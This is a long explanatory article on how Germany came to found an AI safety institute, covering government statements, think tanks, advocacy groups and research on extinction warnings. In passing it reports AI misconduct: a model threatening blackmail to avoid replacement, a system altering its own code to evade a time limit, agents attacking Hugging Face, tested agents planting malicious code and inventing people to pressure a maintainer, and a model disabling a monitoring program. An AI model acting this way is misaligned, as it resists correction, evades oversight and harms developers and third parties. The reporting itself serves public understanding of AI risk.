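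The sums were also small. Phases three to five alone last about three years, so the programme costs at most about €8 million a year. In its reply, the government said it had spent a further €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary research into safe and ethically responsible AI. It added that some such research also takes place at five university AI centres, which together receive €50 million a year for all their work. Britain's institute alone has £66 million a year.

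### Why leave it to Brussels?

The July 2025 reply, again to questions from the AfD, is the fullest official explanation of this course. The party's members asked about an Anthropic test in which the model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private life to avoid being replaced. It did so in 84% of runs, in a scenario that Anthropic had designed to leave the model few other options. The members also cited a Japanese system that had changed its own code to get around a time limit. They asked how the government would stop such models from becoming uncontrollable, and whether it was considering a moratorium on systems able to modify themselves.

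The ministry for digital affairs, answering for the government, said it had no further information about Anthropic's test. It did not say whether it wanted a moratorium, and answered that question and three others together by explaining the AI Act. It said that the EU regulates models, that the AI Office supervises them directly and watches for unforeseen risks on behalf of the member states, and that Germany planned no additional national rules. The strongest models need no licence, but their makers must notify the Commission, and the EU's code of practice provides for outside evaluations. The government said it relied on several sources, including Bengio's report, for its general picture of what models can do.

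The officials' phrase "no further information" is a little embarrassing, because Anthropic had published a detailed account of the test two months earlier. They may have meant only that they knew nothing beyond what was public. Either way, nobody in the ministry seems to have thought it their job to form an opinion about the experiment.

There is a good case for pooling such work in Brussels, better than the one the ministry made. Britain's institute had more than 100 employees by early 2025. If all 27 EU countries built one like it, they would need at least 2,700 specialists in a field where AI companies can outbid any ministry, and the institutes would mostly test the same dozen models and get much the same results. Developers would face 27 requests for access and would probably grant the first two or three. The AI Office also has the legal power to demand documents and access to a model,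 whereas a national institute can only request them. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), a study by lawyers who favour a strong German institute, cites reporting that even the British institute has had trouble getting access to models before release.

However, the official argument shows only that Germany needs no rules of its own, not that it can do without its own expertise. If the AI Office reports that a new model makes attacks on water utilities much easier, someone in Berlin has to understand the report, judge what it means for German water utilities and tell the interior minister by the next morning.

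Fox and Leicht added two objections that are harder to answer. The AI Office has no mandate for national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states. Because it is a regulator, companies may also be reluctant to show it anything they don't have to. Pralle and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU market as a whole, so the definition does not cover a danger that mainly concerns one country. Without its own capacity, Germany depends on what foreign institutes choose to share, and they are least likely to share information that affects their own countries' interests.

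A few well-staffed institutes would meet both sides' concerns reasonably well if the AI Office used its legal powers where the institutes had none. France had announced its own institute in early 2025. Because Germany is the EU's largest member, the argument for pooling was always weaker for it than for Luxembourg.

### Mythos

The new government under Friedrich Merz, which took office in May 2025, had other priorities. Its coalition agreement promised to make Germany an "AI nation", above all by investing in computing power. Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger, a former business executive, was still promoting AI development on 20 March 2026, when the Bundestag debated the German law to implement the AI Act. Wildberger (2026), in *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, began with a young founder from Munich whose program made factories up to 20% more efficient. He said the founder's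 first customer was an American company because the legal framework there was faster, and that this "must not happen to us".

Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, changed the discussion. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, it carried out long chains of attacks on simulated company networks by itself, including one with 32 steps. On 7 May, the industry letter *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026) cited these tests and warned that Europe had neither access to such models nor a reliable understanding of them. People in Germany debated whether criminals could use Mythos against the financial system. According to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch 2026), that debate brought the idea of such an institute to wider attention.

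The industry association Bitkom, which had backed light regulation for years, came to the same view. In June, its *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) described Germany as inadequately prepared because the government did not know in enough detail what frontier models could do. Bitkom also reminded the government of its Seoul commitment.

The National Security Council, a committee of the chancellor and senior ministers, decided on 8 June 2026 to found a German AI safety institute, more than two years after the Seoul summit. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the institute was to assess AI risks, promote exchange with other countries and examine laws for emergencies. Wildberger wanted to model it on the British one and staff it with top experts, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*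 (2026).

The order of events suggests that the government acted because of the threat of hacking, not the warnings of extinction. Scientists had warned of extinction for three years, and Germany had signed declarations about catastrophic harm and models that evade oversight, but it had not founded an institute. Then Mythos appeared, a model that could break into a bank, and ministers acted within about two months. Advocates of an institute had proposals ready when the council needed one, but it seems very unlikely that the decision would have come in June without Mythos.

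### An institute without walls

Germany's AI safety institute began work in Berlin on 31 August 2026 with little ceremony, as dpa-AFX noted in *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). In its first phase it is a virtual institution staffed by two existing authorities. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles security, mainly what models can do in cyberattacks. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications and energy grids, handles broader safety questions. Invest in Berlin, the capital's business promotion site, reported that both would also look increasingly at loss of control over powerful systems. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt stressed that AI must remain controllable, but he also wanted Germany to keep pace with it.

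Three years after Bletchley, a German state body has loss of control over AI in its remit, but it is unclear how much it will do about it. Pralle and colleagues think the council's decision refers mainly to cybersecurity. Proposals in the German debate also cover chemical, biological and nuclear risks and loss of control. The digital ministry has promised a broader second phase but has not defined its scope.

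Starting with only cyberattacks would still cover part of what needs measuring, because the BSI is well placed to test how good a model is at finding security holes. Such a test would show what a model can do when asked, but loss of control also depends on what it does without being asked, as with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and on whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Measuring those things is closer to the work of Thilo Hagendorff's and Jonas Geiping's groups than to the BSI's usual work.

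The institute is supposed to advise the government and will have no regulatory powers. Developers are more likely to show an unreleased model to a scientific partner than to an authority that can punish them. OpenAI evidently had no objection, since on 5 August it declared in the Bundestag's lobby register that it was campaigning for such an institute and offering its experience from abroad (OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026)). Companies have less reason to fear an institute that can't forbid anything, although it could still publish or pass on results that embarrass them.

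The choice of host authorities could undermine this plan. On 29 July, a month before the launch, Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced its central role in enforcing the AI Act in Germany. A developer might want to tell the institute in confidence that its new model switched off a monitoring program during internal tests. But if the agency's enforcement staff found out, the agency could ask the European Commission to take action against the developer. Knowing this, the developer might say nothing. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two authorities and withhold information about individual companies.

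That would protect the developer's trust, but the institute might learn that a particular model is dangerous and be unable to tell the people with the power to act. Developers of the strongest models must report serious incidents to the AI Office anyway, but a worrying result in a laboratory test might not count as one. No design removes this problem entirely, and the British institute has chosen to protect developers' trust.

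Pay is the more ordinary difficulty. Public-sector salaries in Germany can't compete with those of AI companies, and federally funded bodies may not normally pay more than the state does. Pralle and colleagues would like to avoid this by making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government, as Fox and Leicht had already proposed. The model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. Under its own law, SPRIND can decide for itself to pay staff more when it has compelling reasons, and it may carry 30% of its yearly federal funding over into later years. Proposals for the new institute's budget start at €60 million a year, so on the same terms it could keep

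€60,000,000 × 0.30 = €18,000,000

in reserve for a model that nobody expected when parliament passed the budget. The company form alone achieves nothing, since parliament would have to grant both freedoms by law.

Politicians argued about where to put the institute. Saarland offered to cover its rent for a time, Bavaria wanted it in Munich, and members of the Bundestag supported Dresden and Darmstadt. Berlin was chosen for the first phase because it is close to the ministries. The location for the second phase was still undecided at the launch.

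### The slowdown calls

Two weeks after the institute opened, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The federal government was sceptical. By 14 September it had rejected the idea for Europe, according to the news headline *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026).

This answered a slightly different question from the one Amodei had raised. He wanted limits on the companies that build the most capable models, and none of those is German. A slowdown in California would not restrict German developers and might help them catch up. German companies that use American models would have to wait longer for better ones, which is a real disadvantage, but the government's first concern seems to have been that someone might ask Europe to slow down as well. Volker Wissing had reacted in much the same way to Italy's ban on ChatGPT in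 2023.

When Donald Trump wanted to call AI "superintelligence" in public communication, the German government was sceptical and preferred to keep the term "artificial intelligence" (*Bundesregierung will am Begriff Künstliche Intelligenz festhalten* (2026)).

Yet ministers no longer treated autonomous AI as science fiction. By the end of September, Wildberger was warning of the technology's risks because incidents with independently acting AI were increasing, and he demanded more safety from AI companies (*Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen* (2026)). His warning is difficult to reconcile with the government's statement three years earlier that the risks of such systems materialise only when somebody uses them. On 7 October, the government appeared with TÜV, Germany's technical inspection body, and expressed what n-tv's *Bundesregierung warnt, aber der Weltuntergang fällt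 derzeit aus* ("Government warns, but the end of the world is cancelled for now") (2026) called constructive optimism.

Merz spoke at the government's Digital Summit on 2 November. He described an epochal change that would shift power and resources on a huge scale, and said that politicians should respond calmly, guided by values and at the pace of human life. The Tageblatt's *Merz* (2026) took this to mean that he saw no reason to rush regardless of the consequences. But dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung wirbt für Tempo im KI-Wettlauf* (2026) reported from the same day that he wanted Germany and Europe to move faster in the international AI race.

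The second message had more policy behind it. In a report published that day, the AI Taskforce, which coordinates the government's AI policy, wrote that Germany had at most 18 months to set the right course before it fell behind. In *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary for netzpolitik.org, Leisegang (2026) describes the plan as a double strategy of relying on American frontier models for now and developing German ones to compete with them later. He doubts that this can work with a fraction of the American companies' capital. He also complains that the government had hardly any civil society groups at the summit and so missed the chance to discuss the shift of power that Merz had mentioned. He names the environment, work, education and consumer protection as neglected subjects, but not loss of control, so even this critic of the government was asking for a different debate from Amodei's.

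Amodei had written in September that a dangerous swarm of agents might be six to twelve months away. The Taskforce's deadline was hardly longer, but it was for catching up. Germany could combine catching up with guarding against the danger if it made access for its new institute a condition of buying American models, since a large customer has some influence even without a frontier company of its own. There is no sign that the government has tried this.

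As of early December 2026, Germany has no national rules for frontier models and leaves their supervision to the AI Office. The BSI and the Federal Network Agency are still responsible for the institute's work, and the government does not appear to have decided the institute's permanent legal form or where it will be based in its second phase. The government seems not to have publicly answered Amodei's November proposals, which he addressed to American lawmakers.

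## The Berlin think tanks and safety groups

Philip Fox and Anton Leicht, who called for a German AI security institute in March 2025, worked for the KIRA Center (*Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen*, or Center for AI Risks and Impacts) in Berlin. KIRA was a tiny organisation, one of the few in the capital with staff whose main job was to interest the federal government in the dangers of advanced AI.

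### KIRA's people and donors

Daniel Privitera, a doctoral student at Oxford, and Charlotte Siegmann founded KIRA in 2023 as a small non-profit company. Its first financial year began in March, the month of the pause letter. Its money is fairly easy to trace because organisations that regularly lobby the German parliament or government must declare their main donors and their spending on lobbying in a public register, the Lobbyregister.

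KIRA first registered in the Lobbyregister on 2 January 2024. The register's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024) lists Privitera as managing director and Leicht as the only employee who lobbied. Leicht had worked for a member of the Bundestag until the end of 2022. KIRA had also registered Fox by 30 June 2026, according to the register's later *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). Siegmann appears in neither entry, though KIRA had to name only its managers and lobbyists.

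Organisations may declare amounts in steps of €10,000, so the table gives ranges. The 2023 figures come from KIRA's updated entry of April 2024 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2024), and the 2024 figures come from a later edition (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025).

| | March–December 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All donations | €70,000–80,000 | €140,000–150,000 | €170,000–180,000 |
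| GTR Foundation | €30,000–40,000 | €30,000–40,000 | €110,000–120,000 |
| Reinhard Wiesemann | €10,000–20,000 | €50,000–60,000 | €30,000–40,000 |
| Other named donors | none | Joel Richard, €40,000–50,000 | Mercator Stiftung, €10,000–20,000 |
| Spending on lobbying | €20,000–30,000 | €40,000–50,000 | €110,000–120,000 |
| Full-time posts in lobbying | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.25 |

KIRA took no public grants above €10,000 in any of these years. Its spending on lobbying more than doubled in 2025, the year it campaigned for an institute, and the GTR Foundation's share of donations rose to between 61% and 71%. All the donations together come to at most €410,000. Britain's AI Security Institute, which KIRA wanted Germany to copy, has a yearly budget of over €76 million by Bitkom's conversion, or about €410,000 every two days.

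### From extinction to national security

When the extinction statement came out in May 2023, Siegmann defended it in The Decoder's *Existential risk*. She conceded that talk of AI ending humanity can feel like science fiction, but thought there were many reasons to worry, including abuse, competition, ignorance, carelessness and the unsolved problem of controlling present and future systems.

Six months later, on 24 November 2023, Table.Media published an interview with KIRA's Privitera under the title "We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models". Germany, France and Italy had proposed self-regulation for large models six days earlier. Privitera's position was a sensible compromise for someone worried about extreme risks. If the danger comes from the most capable models, strict legal rules for those few cover most of it and give start-ups with modest models little reason to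 object. KIRA's registered aim was to require developers of general-purpose models, and not just the companies using them, to disclose information and test their models.

By October 2024 the vocabulary had changed. In *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*, Privitera and Leicht (2024) described AI as a former niche topic that had become central to economic and security policy. They complained that other countries were quickly setting up security authorities and recruiting technical talent while Germany showed far too little determination. In their March 2025 article, Fox and Leicht described AI as a military danger when geopolitical rivals use it, and did not mention extinction or loss of control.

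KIRA's largest publication went further in this direction. Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera (2025), in *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, argue that Germany needs many more data centres to stay competitive and sovereign. Monika Schnitzer chairs the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, so she was a valuable co-author for a think tank of this size. They estimate that Germany has less than 2% of the world's AI computing power, and they set out three strategies for the end of 2028, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

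- using AI in some parts of the economy and administration would take 850,000 chips
- using it everywhere would take 3.4 million
- using it everywhere and also training German frontier models would take 6 million

Jupiter, the supercomputer in Jülich, has about 24,000 GPUs, so the most ambitious strategy would take roughly 250 machines like it and 5.9 gigawatts of electrical power.

A center for AI risks was thus explaining to the government what it would take to build frontier models in Germany. Fox and colleagues present this as one option and also ask for better protection of data centres. But someone who fears a race between AI developers would normally hesitate to add a competitor. Two arguments might reconcile the positions: that a country without computing power has no say in how others use theirs, and that a state can more easily inspect sovereign data centres. Fox and colleagues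 make versions of both for the sake of German independence and security, without mentioning an AI that escapes control.

KIRA's German publications of 2025 retained abuse and competition from Siegmann's five reasons for worry but dropped the problem of control. KIRA may have learned what ministers listen to, but its staff had also changed, and so had the occasion. In 2023 a journalist wanted a comment on extinction, whereas in 2025 KIRA was asking for a budget. Privitera had evidently not lost interest in the problem of control, since he was meanwhile a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, which covers it.

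If loss of control is left out, a ministry that founds an institute to deal with foreign hackers may see no reason to fund research on that risk.

### The argument for an institute

Fox and Leicht start from what they call a bet. They write that the United States and China both expect AI to become central to the economy and society within a few years and regard it as a technology with military uses. Both governments therefore support domestic companies and try to control dangerous development at home and abroad, for example with export bans.

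Fox and Leicht leave open whether the bet will pay off, and their argument doesn't need it to be likely. Suppose an institute costs €60 million a year, which was their figure for Britain's, and that a serious AI-assisted attack on German infrastructure would cost €6 billion. If the institute lowers the yearly probability of such an attack by one percentage point, it saves on average

0.01 × €6,000,000,000 = €60,000,000

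a year and pays for itself. The €6 billion and the one percentage point are both invented. The second is the more doubtful, since an institute that can only advise lowers a risk only if somebody takes the advice.

They then argue that Germany can't count on its allies. In their view, it is at most a peripheral opponent in Chinese plans and, especially under Trump, not necessarily an essential partner in American ones. They cite a report from the Hoover Institution, a conservative American think tank, that proposes a coalition of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. One think tank's proposal is weak evidence of what a government will do, but the dispute over Claude Mythos a year later partly supported their argument, because German companies complained that Europe had no access to the model. The companies could complain in such detail because Britain's institute had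 published its tests. Those results gave Germany a warning, but it had neither the model nor a public body responsible for repeating the tests.

Fox and Leicht also make a related point, which is probably the strongest in the article. They write that even a generous ally will share sensitive findings only if it knows that someone in the German government has the expertise to assess them and work out what to do. This would be true even if Washington and London were entirely reliable.

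Fox and Leicht also rule out the European AI Office, which has no mandate for national security, and the Federal Network Agency, which was going to supervise the market under the AI Act. The new institute would have only three tasks: spotting new trends in AI and their political implications, advising the government on AI and national security, and doing technical research on threats that use AI. They explicitly exclude the general social consequences of AI and any new regulation.

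Researchers at DFKI wanted the institute to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in work, healthcare and policing, according to Wählisch. An institute with all these duties might do none of them well, which is a reason to prefer KIRA's narrower remit. But "threats that make use of AI" fits a hacker using a model better than a model that attacks without being told to, so a strict reading would exclude the incident at Hugging Face.

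Finally, Fox and Leicht point to Britain as proof that such an institute can succeed. They credit the British institute with helping to make the country the third most important force in global AI policy, after the United States and China. Google DeepMind's presence in London seems at least as good an explanation. The institute also looks like a less straightforward example than it did in March 2025. In July 2026, Wählisch reports, AI agents that it was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and was not actively watching them. To its credit, it found the problem itself and disclosed it, but a government that sets up a laboratory for dangerous systems also takes on the risk of an accident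 there.

Wählisch also points out that the institute depends on companies for access, which gives it a reason not to criticise them too loudly, and that a company can cite state testing in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found. Fox and Leicht count the lack of regulatory power as an advantage, and it may help an institute see unreleased models, but it doesn't help the institute act on any problems it finds.

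### Was Germany really alone with Italy?

According to the article's introduction, only Germany and Italy were still outside the international network of AI safety institutes. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the network had ten founding members, counting the EU, and nearly every country was outside it. India was also outside the network, though Fox and Leicht list it among the countries that had recognised the need for an institute.

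Further down they correctly limit the claim to the eleven signatories of the Seoul text on institutes. Nine of the eleven were in the network, and the other two were Germany and Italy. The network's tenth founding member, Kenya, had not signed the text. The comparison is fair because these eleven governments had said they wanted such cooperation. But a minister who read only the introduction would have thought Germany far more isolated than it was.

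### What came of it

KIRA sent the article on the day it appeared, 17 March 2025, to the Chancellery, the foreign office and the ministries for digital affairs and economics. In September, in response to the digital ministry's request for contributions to its data-centre strategy, KIRA sent the data-centre study to the Chancellery, five ministries, the parliamentary groups and members of parliament. Bitkom's *Towards a Better Environment for Frontier AI in Europe* (2025) announces a keynote speech that Privitera gave that month at an industry conference in Berlin. The talk's title presented frontier AI as something to attract.

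It is hard to show what these channels achieved. KIRA wanted the AI Act to impose binding duties on developers, with the strict ones reserved for the strongest models, and the final law has both. But Spain had proposed two tiers before Privitera gave his interview, and talks had already broken down over them. KIRA then urged the German government to approve the compromise, and Germany and every other member state did. The law would probably have looked much the same without KIRA's efforts.

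It is harder to tell whether KIRA influenced the decision to found the institute. The National Security Council made that decision almost 15 months after the article, and ministers seem to have acted because of Mythos. A group of German AI researchers had also already called for an institute in an open letter, which Fox and Leicht cite. In June 2026 Bitkom asked for the institute to be a state-owned limited company, with an exception from the pay limits for federally funded bodies and eventual access to classified information. KIRA had registered the same three requests by the end of 2025. Bitkom doesn't cite KIRA and might have arrived at the same list by studying SPRIND and the British institute, but the match is close enough to make some influence plausible.

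The government has so far adopted less of this design than Bitkom did. It placed the first phase inside two authorities, including the Federal Network Agency, although Fox and Leicht had wanted a clear separation from that agency. According to the legal think tank LawAI, the digital ministry describes the build-up as modular and gradual, so the kind of company KIRA proposed is still possible.

KIRA's staff had a clearer role in two international documents. Privitera was a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report and a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, according to Bitkom's *Daniel Privitera*. Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox* names Fox as a co-author of the report. As a lead writer, Privitera had more say over the report's text than Antonio Krüger, Germany's official representative, who could only comment on drafts.

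The code affects developers more directly. The finished chapter requires developers of the strongest models to examine four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A year later the industry association Bitkom wanted the German institute to concentrate on the same four. Privitera was one of several people who led the drafting, so it is unclear how much of this is due to him. But by 2026 Bitkom was explicitly describing loss of control as a task for the state, which KIRA had avoided doing in its own case for the institute. Bitkom also wanted at least €100 million for the first two years, or €50 million a year, and at least €75 million a year after that. KIRA had suggested around €60 million a year.

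### Groups with other aims

The Berlin think tank interface, called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung until 2024, is larger than KIRA. Its researchers publish explainers and proposals for regulation, brief politicians and appear at parliamentary hearings (interface's *About us*). They study technologies together with their supply chains and geopolitics. Sabrina Küspert, who specialises in the governance of general-purpose AI, worked there as an AI expert before joining a Mercator fellowship programme (Mercator Kolleg's *Sabrina Küspert*). It is hard to count interface for or against the warnings, because general-purpose models also raise questions about market power and liability, and its staff can work on them without taking any view on extinction.

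Berlin also has informal AI safety groups, in which students and engineers read papers together and look for ways into research. They usually aim to train and connect people, so their success would show up years later, and mostly in laboratories rather than ministries.

PauseAI Germany is a branch of an international protest movement. Unlike KIRA, it says openly, in *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern* ("We can still prevent loss of control over AI"), that companies are working towards a superintelligence nobody knows how to control, and that many researchers warn it could wipe out humanity. The group is also in the lobby register, where it lists demonstrations, consultations and advice for politicians, and demands a ban on developing superintelligence under international law (Lobbyregister, 2026).

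The group's conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus and public approval, follow the Statement on Superintelligence. It makes four more specific demands in the Lobbyregister's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026): an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to license training runs; technical thresholds above which a system needs a licence; independent safety tests before release; and ways for countries to verify that others are complying. The group wants Germany to press for all this in the EU and the UN.

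The licence for training matters more than the test before release. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. A licensing authority could at least have required better containment before training began. The comparison with nuclear inspections is reasonable up to a point, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But the plan needs American and Chinese consent, so PauseAI is in effect asking Berlin for diplomacy, and Germany has little to offer either country in return. There is no sign yet that PauseAI has changed any government policy. In September 2026 the government rejected even a slowdown for Europe, which suggests that PauseAI is still far from persuading it.

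### Does talk of extinction move people?

As a protest group, PauseAI depends more on public support than a think tank does, and the available evidence is discouraging. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while warnings about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group.

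Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself sounds absurd. They also engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives, which is hard with a superintelligence. Online search data fit these explanations. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

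Many people worry about AI, even though few would join a demonstration about it. In several polls, about 60% said they were worried about losing control of AI. But in a survey of around 2,000 people in each of five countries, including Germany, respondents ranked AI as a smaller problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

The message test was separate from the five-country survey, so its ranking isn't a finding about Germans. It was also about mobilising the public, and offers little guidance on persuading an official in the Chancellery. The nuclear debate is a counterexample, since fear of annihilation brought huge crowds onto West German streets in the early 1980s. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a similar case, the 1983 film *The Day After*, and answer that many people then still remembered bombed cities. That seems plausible for Germany, and it suggests that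 the result could change once people have an AI disaster to remember. Mythos had an effect on ministers, probably in part because anyone can picture an empty bank account.

The authors take extinction seriously, but they want campaigners to use everyday worries to create demand for rules that would also reduce the catastrophic risks. But the resulting rules may address only those worries. A law that protects children from chatbots could be excellent and still leave nobody checking whether a frontier model deceives its developers. Campaigners who talk about jobs while mainly fearing extinction would also give their critics a fair reason to distrust them.

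### Two party foundations

German parties have foundations close to them that run conferences and publish magazines. Two of these foundations have taken up the subject in quite different ways. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation is close to the CDU, Chancellor Merz's party. On 7 October 2026, the blog of the foundation's magazine, *Die Politische Meinung*, published an article on loss of control, *Gezüchtet, nicht gebaut* ("Grown, not built"). In it, Balde (2026) writes that we do not fully understand AI systems and are developing the next generation anyway.

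Benjamin Balde begins with the Hugging Face attack and stresses that the OpenAI models knew perfectly well they were not allowed to do it. "Knew" is a contentious word for a machine, but the distinction matters because clearer wording can help when a model misses a rule, but not when it registers the rule and breaks it anyway. One article doesn't commit the foundation, let alone the party, to its argument, and the government expressed constructive optimism the same day. Still, a reader close to the governing party could now find the argument in a familiar magazine without visiting a protest group's website.

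The Friedrich Naumann Foundation is close to the liberal FDP, which was Volker Wissing's party when he opposed strict rules for large models. Its paper *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, attributes the panic about AI largely to money. It argues that billionaires close to effective altruism, among them Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, shaped research, public debate and politics by putting hundreds of millions of dollars into organisations that study existential risk. The foundation objects that the underlying ethics do not reflect any consensus in society, and fears that this mostly Anglo-American debate could enter Europe unnoticed. AlgorithmWatch makes a similar complaint about funders.

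The foundation's best example of political influence is SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of large AI models. It is an odd choice, because the governor vetoed the bill in 2024, as its opponents, including large AI companies, had wanted. The money evidently did help to get the bill written and debated.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation makes a better argument when it calls for the public to know who funds research on existential risks and who advises politicians. KIRA and PauseAI do not appear to have answered the foundation directly, but both are in the lobby register, and KIRA's entries partly meet the demand. KIRA's named donors include none of the three billionaires, and its total income for 2025 is tiny compared with a budget of hundreds of millions. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that foreign billionaires bought the German debate.

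KIRA has to name its large donors but not its donors' donors, and the Lobbyregister does not show where the GTR Foundation, which gave about two thirds of KIRA's money in 2025, gets its own funds. Even a full list of funders would not settle whether a German institute was a good idea. Bitkom, whose members include nearly all the big technology companies, wanted almost the same institute, with a larger budget in the long run.

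## Do the warnings distract from present harms or serve the companies?

AlgorithmWatch and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation have quite different politics, but both distrust extinction warnings partly because of the money behind them. Whether the warnings also distract people from the harms AI does now is a separate question, because even a sincere warning may distract people, and a company may profit from a warning whether or not it does.

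"Distract" can also mean different things. Readers might worry less about biased software after an article on human extinction. A ministry might fund research on uncontrollable AI instead of research on discrimination. A parliament might write rules for superintelligence and neglect people whom a program has refused a loan. Researchers have tested the first effect fairly well. The only evidence on funding and law is budgets and statutes, which are harder to interpret.

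### What readers worry about

Bastian Zimmermann, who moderated Science Media Center Germany's December 2023 briefing on superintelligence, thought the present problems that the open letters had supposedly obscured were still unsolved. He said that market power had partly got worse, as had the problem that companies hardly have to answer to anybody, and that recent weeks had shown that Sam Altman apparently couldn't be fired. Still, he thought people could now discuss AGI without being accused of distracting from those problems.

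Not everyone on the panel agreed. Kristian Kersting spoke of smoke grenades in the same briefing. In one small case, AGI did take time from a current issue. Journalists sent in questions about the EU's AI Act, then in its last days of negotiation, and Zimmermann postponed them to keep the time for AGI. He was already planning a separate briefing on the law, so the questions waited only six days.

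Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about other harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments, conducted with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The two political scientists work in Zurich, but 9,300 of their participants were in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

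The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

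People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, their concern about present harms should have fallen. The table shows how much that concern changed.

| Rating of present harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
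|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, but only the +0.18 is statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 5%, about

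69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

of them would look significant by luck even if the headlines did nothing at all.

The drop of 0.42 points is the only result that fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (a corrected p-value of 0.051, where the threshold is 0.05). Critics could fairly have cited it if Hoes and Gilardi had stopped after two experiments, but in the third, with 4,800 people, the effect was slightly positive. The uncorrected p-value in that experiment was 0.45, which implies a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.29 points. A real drop of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale therefore remains possible, but a drop of 0.42 is unlikely.

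The paper's title slightly overstates the finding. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a claim their numbers support. Hoes was similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

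Participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, roughly as high as that of present harms. Anyone who seriously pictures the end of humanity should rate it worse than job losses, so many participants probably didn't take the catastrophe quite literally.

The experiments also didn't test the most plausible way a newspaper could distract its readers, which is by running an article about extinction in place of one about bias. The control group read no headlines, so the extinction headlines didn't replace any about bias. The Humboldt Institute's bloggers criticized *Der Spiegel* for this kind of replacement, saying its story on killer robots had left little room for the actual negotiations. An experiment with five headlines in one sitting also can't measure the effect of years of such coverage.

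Hoes and Gilardi also did not study ministries, funders or editors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, treats their result as evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment in Germany, where newspapers may cover AI differently. Still, the best available evidence goes against critics who say that frightened people forget about discrimination.

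### The argument taken apart

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) wrote out the distraction argument as premises and a conclusion. They collected it from the press, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru.

In Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from real harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract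 anyone.

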